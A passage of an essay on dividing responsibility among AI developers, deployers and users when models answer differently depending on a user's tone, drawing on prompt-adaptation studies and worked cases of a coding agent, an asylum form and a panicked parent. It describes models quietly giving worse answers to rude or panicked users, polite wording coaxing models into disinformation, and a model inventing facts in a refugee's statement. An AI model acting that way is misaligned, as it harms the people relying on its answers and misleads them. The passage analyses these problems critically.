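But AI companies can see far more than a hospital manager can. They can search millions of conversations for requests that users had to repeat, and run their own tests without waiting for complaints. Competition also gives them a reason to fix faults that drive customers away. These replies are good but incomplete, because a search can't find messages that people reworded in their heads before typing. The hospital evidence makes the worry reasonable, but no study has tested whether giving users guidance makes AI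 developers slower to fix faults.

The case for repairing models is stronger where people exploit their sensitivity to tone. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) cites research showing that polite wording makes models more willing to produce disinformation. Usage guidance can't solve that problem, because the people causing it don't want to follow the guidance.

### What only the user knows

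The best argument for putting the burden on users is that a good answer depends on what they want and what has happened to them. Only they can supply that information, so they have to put it into words.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) provide unusually direct evidence in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023, they asked people to recreate a picture by describing it to an image generator. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 secretly rewriting the person's descriptions, and analyzed results from 1,893 participants.

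People using DALL-E 3 copied a target picture more closely than people using DALL-E 2. Running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 produced 51% of the improvement, so the other 49% came from people changing how they wrote for the better model. GPT-4's rewriting of the prompts erased 58% of the improvement. Unlike the participants, GPT-4 could not see the target picture, so it probably added details that didn't belong.

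Those who would put the burden on developers can reply that a model with enough context needs less help, as the longer conversations studied by Sarkar and colleagues suggest, and that a model can also ask questions. But the user still has to supply the context or answer the questions.

The experiment with pictures supports making users responsible for describing what they want, but not for managing the model's reaction to tone. Adding an insult or a polite prefix to a prompt doesn't change how well it describes the picture the user has in mind.

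### Clear requests as a general skill

Stating a goal and giving relevant details also helps when writing to a colleague or a landlord. Because the skill is useful beyond AI, the argument goes, people should learn it instead of waiting for developers to make it unnecessary. Anthropic found that experienced users succeed more often, which is consistent with this argument but doesn't show that they learned to write better requests.

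Jahani and colleagues use a simple mathematical model that helps to weigh the argument. The quality of a result, Q, depends on the model's capacity θ, the user's skill s and the effort x that the user puts into the prompt:

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx).

If each unit of effort costs the user k, someone who balances quality against effort reaches a quality of

Q* = 1 − k / (θs).

With k = 0.05 and a model capacity of 0.4, a fully skilled user (s = 1) reaches a quality of 0.875, and a user with half that skill reaches 0.75. If the developer doubles the model's capacity to 0.8, the two users reach about 0.94 and 0.875. Skill still helps, but the gap between them halves, from 0.125 to about 0.06.

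The less skilled user's best effort level also falls, from 6.9 units to 5.2. Jahani and colleagues say that a more capable model encourages more effort, but their formula implies this only when θs is less than about 2.7 times k. In this example, a better model gives the less skilled user a better result for less work. These results are calculated from the formula rather than measured, and the formula represents all skill as a single quantity.

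Germani and Spitale argue that treating prompting as a kind of mastery can lead users to polish prompts when they should be learning the subject and checking the answer. Their objection is strongest against tricks of tone, such as learning which greeting suits a particular model, because these may stop working after the next update. Learning to list symptoms in order, by contrast, would help a patient at any clinic.

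### Users who want tone to matter

Some people use tone to steer a model. A novelist may write in a bitter voice to get a bitter scene, and a busy manager may be curt to get a short reply. If a developer trained the model to ignore tone completely, both would lose a convenient way to steer it.

Quality invariance avoids most of this problem because it lets the manner of an answer follow the user's tone. The novelist can have a bitter scene that is as well written as a cheerful one. Users who want the model to make less effort are a harder case, but a manager who wants a quick, rough estimate instead of careful research can ask for one in a few words. Reading every curt message as a request for less care would harm people who are curt for other reasons.

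A related argument is that removing sensitivity to tone could make a model less capable. A model has to notice tone to tell when someone is joking, grieving or planning violence, and careless training might damage that ability. The training experiments justify some caution about safety, but making Gemma calmer did not lower its scores on standard tests.

A loss of general ability therefore doesn't seem inevitable, but the risk is a reason to measure tact and safety before release. It would also justify leaving a small gap if closing it made the model worse at recognizing danger.

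### Courtesy for its own sake

People may have reasons to be polite to a chatbot even if it answers equally well either way. Rudeness could become a habit that carries over to how they treat other people, or they may not want to be someone who shouts. Some people think that AI systems could have interests that deserve respect. If users owe courtesy anyway, asking for it might not seem like an extra burden.

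This could justify asking people to be civil, but not giving them worse answers. Users learn nothing from a drop in accuracy they can't see, and it can harm someone else. If a father swears at a chatbot while asking about his daughter's fever, a less accurate answer may harm her.

Standards of politeness also differ. A direct request that sounds normal in one language can sound rude when translated into English, and a frightened person may forget their usual courtesies. Experiments on accuracy can't settle what people owe a chatbot, so this argument has to be judged on moral grounds.

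### What deployers can do

A deployer often knows things that the developer doesn't. A hospital, for example, knows that its patients will write while in pain and which symptoms its nurses need to hear about. It can ask about those symptoms in a form, offer several languages and pass difficult conversations to staff. It also chooses to offer patients the model, and often profits from doing so. The argument for making deployers responsible rests on this knowledge and on the principle that those who profit from a risk should bear it.

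The claim about knowledge is usually true, though it holds better for a hospital than for a shop that installs a ready-made chat window. The claim about profit is weaker. A charity may run a chatbot at a loss while the developer earns money from every message. Who profits also has little bearing on who can fix the fault, since a deployer that can't change the model's weights has to rely on instructions and rewriting, which don't always work.

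Testing is also hard for small deployers. If 5,000 small businesses each spent 100 hours testing the same model in different tones, that would take 500,000 hours in total, much of it on work the developer could do once. The developer could publish the results that apply to all of them, so each business would only need to test what is specific to its own customers.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes a more flexible standard, under which each party's liability depends on how well it could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to put things right afterwards. A national bank would carry a substantial share and a dental clinic a small one, though the clinic would still have some duties, such as not requiring one-word answers to medical questions.

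### Three ways to divide the work

Germani and Spitale divide responsibility among developers, institutions, users and society according to the influence each has, and they stress that the shares need not be equal. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that a 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases according to how much each was at fault. These principles don't specify who should do what when a particular message arrives, but three schemes would give clearer answers.

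One scheme divides the burden by type of fault. The developer handles tone, spelling and grammar, while the user, the deployer and the model share the job of getting any facts missing from the message. This matches each task to someone who can do it, but the faults overlap, because fear can make a message both emotional and incomplete.

The burden could be divided by type of user. Professionals would learn to write for the model, while developers and deployers would adapt it to the public. The reason for this split is that professionals have training and paid time. But a model often can't tell who is writing, and a professional in one field is a beginner in most others.

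The burden could be divided by stakes, with developers and deployers meeting a strict standard where a bad answer could cause serious harm, and users adapting where little is at risk. This puts money where it does the most good. But many small losses can add up to a large one, and a person asking about a headache may not know whether it is serious.

*Delegation Rights (2026)*, a paper about AI agents that act through people's online accounts, assigns account holders responsibility for deliberate acts such as giving fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding required warnings. The same reasoning suggests a useful limit on the burden for chatbot users, who would be responsible for lying to the chatbot but not for writing badly.

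The three cases below test the schemes. The table shows who would have to do the work.

| Case | By type of fault | By type of user | By stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer swearing at a coding agent | Developer for the insults; programmer and agent for missing details | Programmer | Depends on what the software does |
| Refugee filling in a form | Developer for the English; refugee, charity and model for the facts | Developer and charity | Developer and charity |
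| Panicked parent | Developer for the panic; parent and model for the facts | Developer | Developer |

#### A programmer swearing at a coding agent

When a programmer types, "still broken you useless piece of junk, fix it," the insult adds no information, and the programmer hasn't said what is broken. A coding agent can often find out by running the program's tests. If every test passes, it should ask the programmer what is wrong.

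Dividing the burden by fault works well when a programmer insults a coding agent. The developer makes sure that the insult doesn't lower the quality of the repair, and the programmer describes any problem the agent can't find itself. If the programmer knows that a bug appears only when a customer pays in euros, withholding that detail wastes time.

If the burden depended on the type of user, programmers would be expected to be civil. This isn't much to ask of a trained adult at work, but the findings from experiments on code conflict about which tones do harm, so it isn't clear what a programmer who cares only about results should change. A hidden bug caused by a programmer's tone could also harm customers who never saw the conversation.

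An error in a hobby game matters much less than one in the software for a pump that delivers medicine. An agent may be working on one small file that doesn't show what the software is for, so the agent's developer can't safely limit careful work to projects that look important.

#### A refugee filling in a form

A woman applying for asylum uses a charity's chatbot and writes, "I leave because police problem. What I put in box 12?" The model should interpret her English as accurately as a lawyer's. But her message leaves out what the police did, when they did it and whether anyone else saw it, and those facts may decide her application.

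All three schemes give her some protection, but only dividing by fault makes clear who should collect the facts. The developer is responsible for how the model handles halting English. The charity knows the form, so it can write short questions and offer them in her language. She supplies the facts, because only she has them.

A model that adds details she didn't give could do serious damage. If it turns "police problem" into a fluent account of an arrest, she may sign a statement about something that never happened. An official who later notices a contradiction may stop believing the rest of her story. The model should leave gaps unfilled, and the charity should have someone read the finished answer back to her in a language she knows well.

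She may also leave something out because she doesn't realize it matters. Splitting the work equally would be unfair because the charity has seen hundreds of these forms and she has seen one. The charity should ask about every important point, and she should answer as truthfully as she can.

#### A panicked parent

A father types, "baby swallowed something off floor cant stop crying HELP." He doesn't say what she swallowed, how old she is or whether she is breathing normally. He is using an ordinary chatbot on his phone, so the model's developer is also its deployer.

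If the burden is divided by type of user, the developer carries it when the user is a member of the public. But a pediatric nurse whose own child is in danger could send the same message. Her training might help her word it better, but it would be absurd to give her a worse answer because she didn't use that training.

Dividing by fault gives the right result for his panic but needs care with the missing facts. If "shared" means the model waits for him to complete his description, the wait may delay help. The model should begin with advice that doesn't depend on the missing facts, such as calling an ambulance at once if she is struggling to breathe. It can then ask what she might have swallowed. His share is to answer if he can, and the model should already have told him what to do if he can't.

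Dividing the burden by stakes also protects parents, as long as the model recognizes the danger. A father might write, "Hi! My daughter swallowed a small shiny disc this morning. She seems fine. How long until it passes?" The disc could be a button battery, which can burn through a child's throat before she shows clear symptoms. If the model raised its standard only for messages that sounded urgent, this calm father would get a worse answer than a frightened one. The developer therefore has to train the model to judge the danger from what has happened to the child, however calm or frightened the parent sounds.
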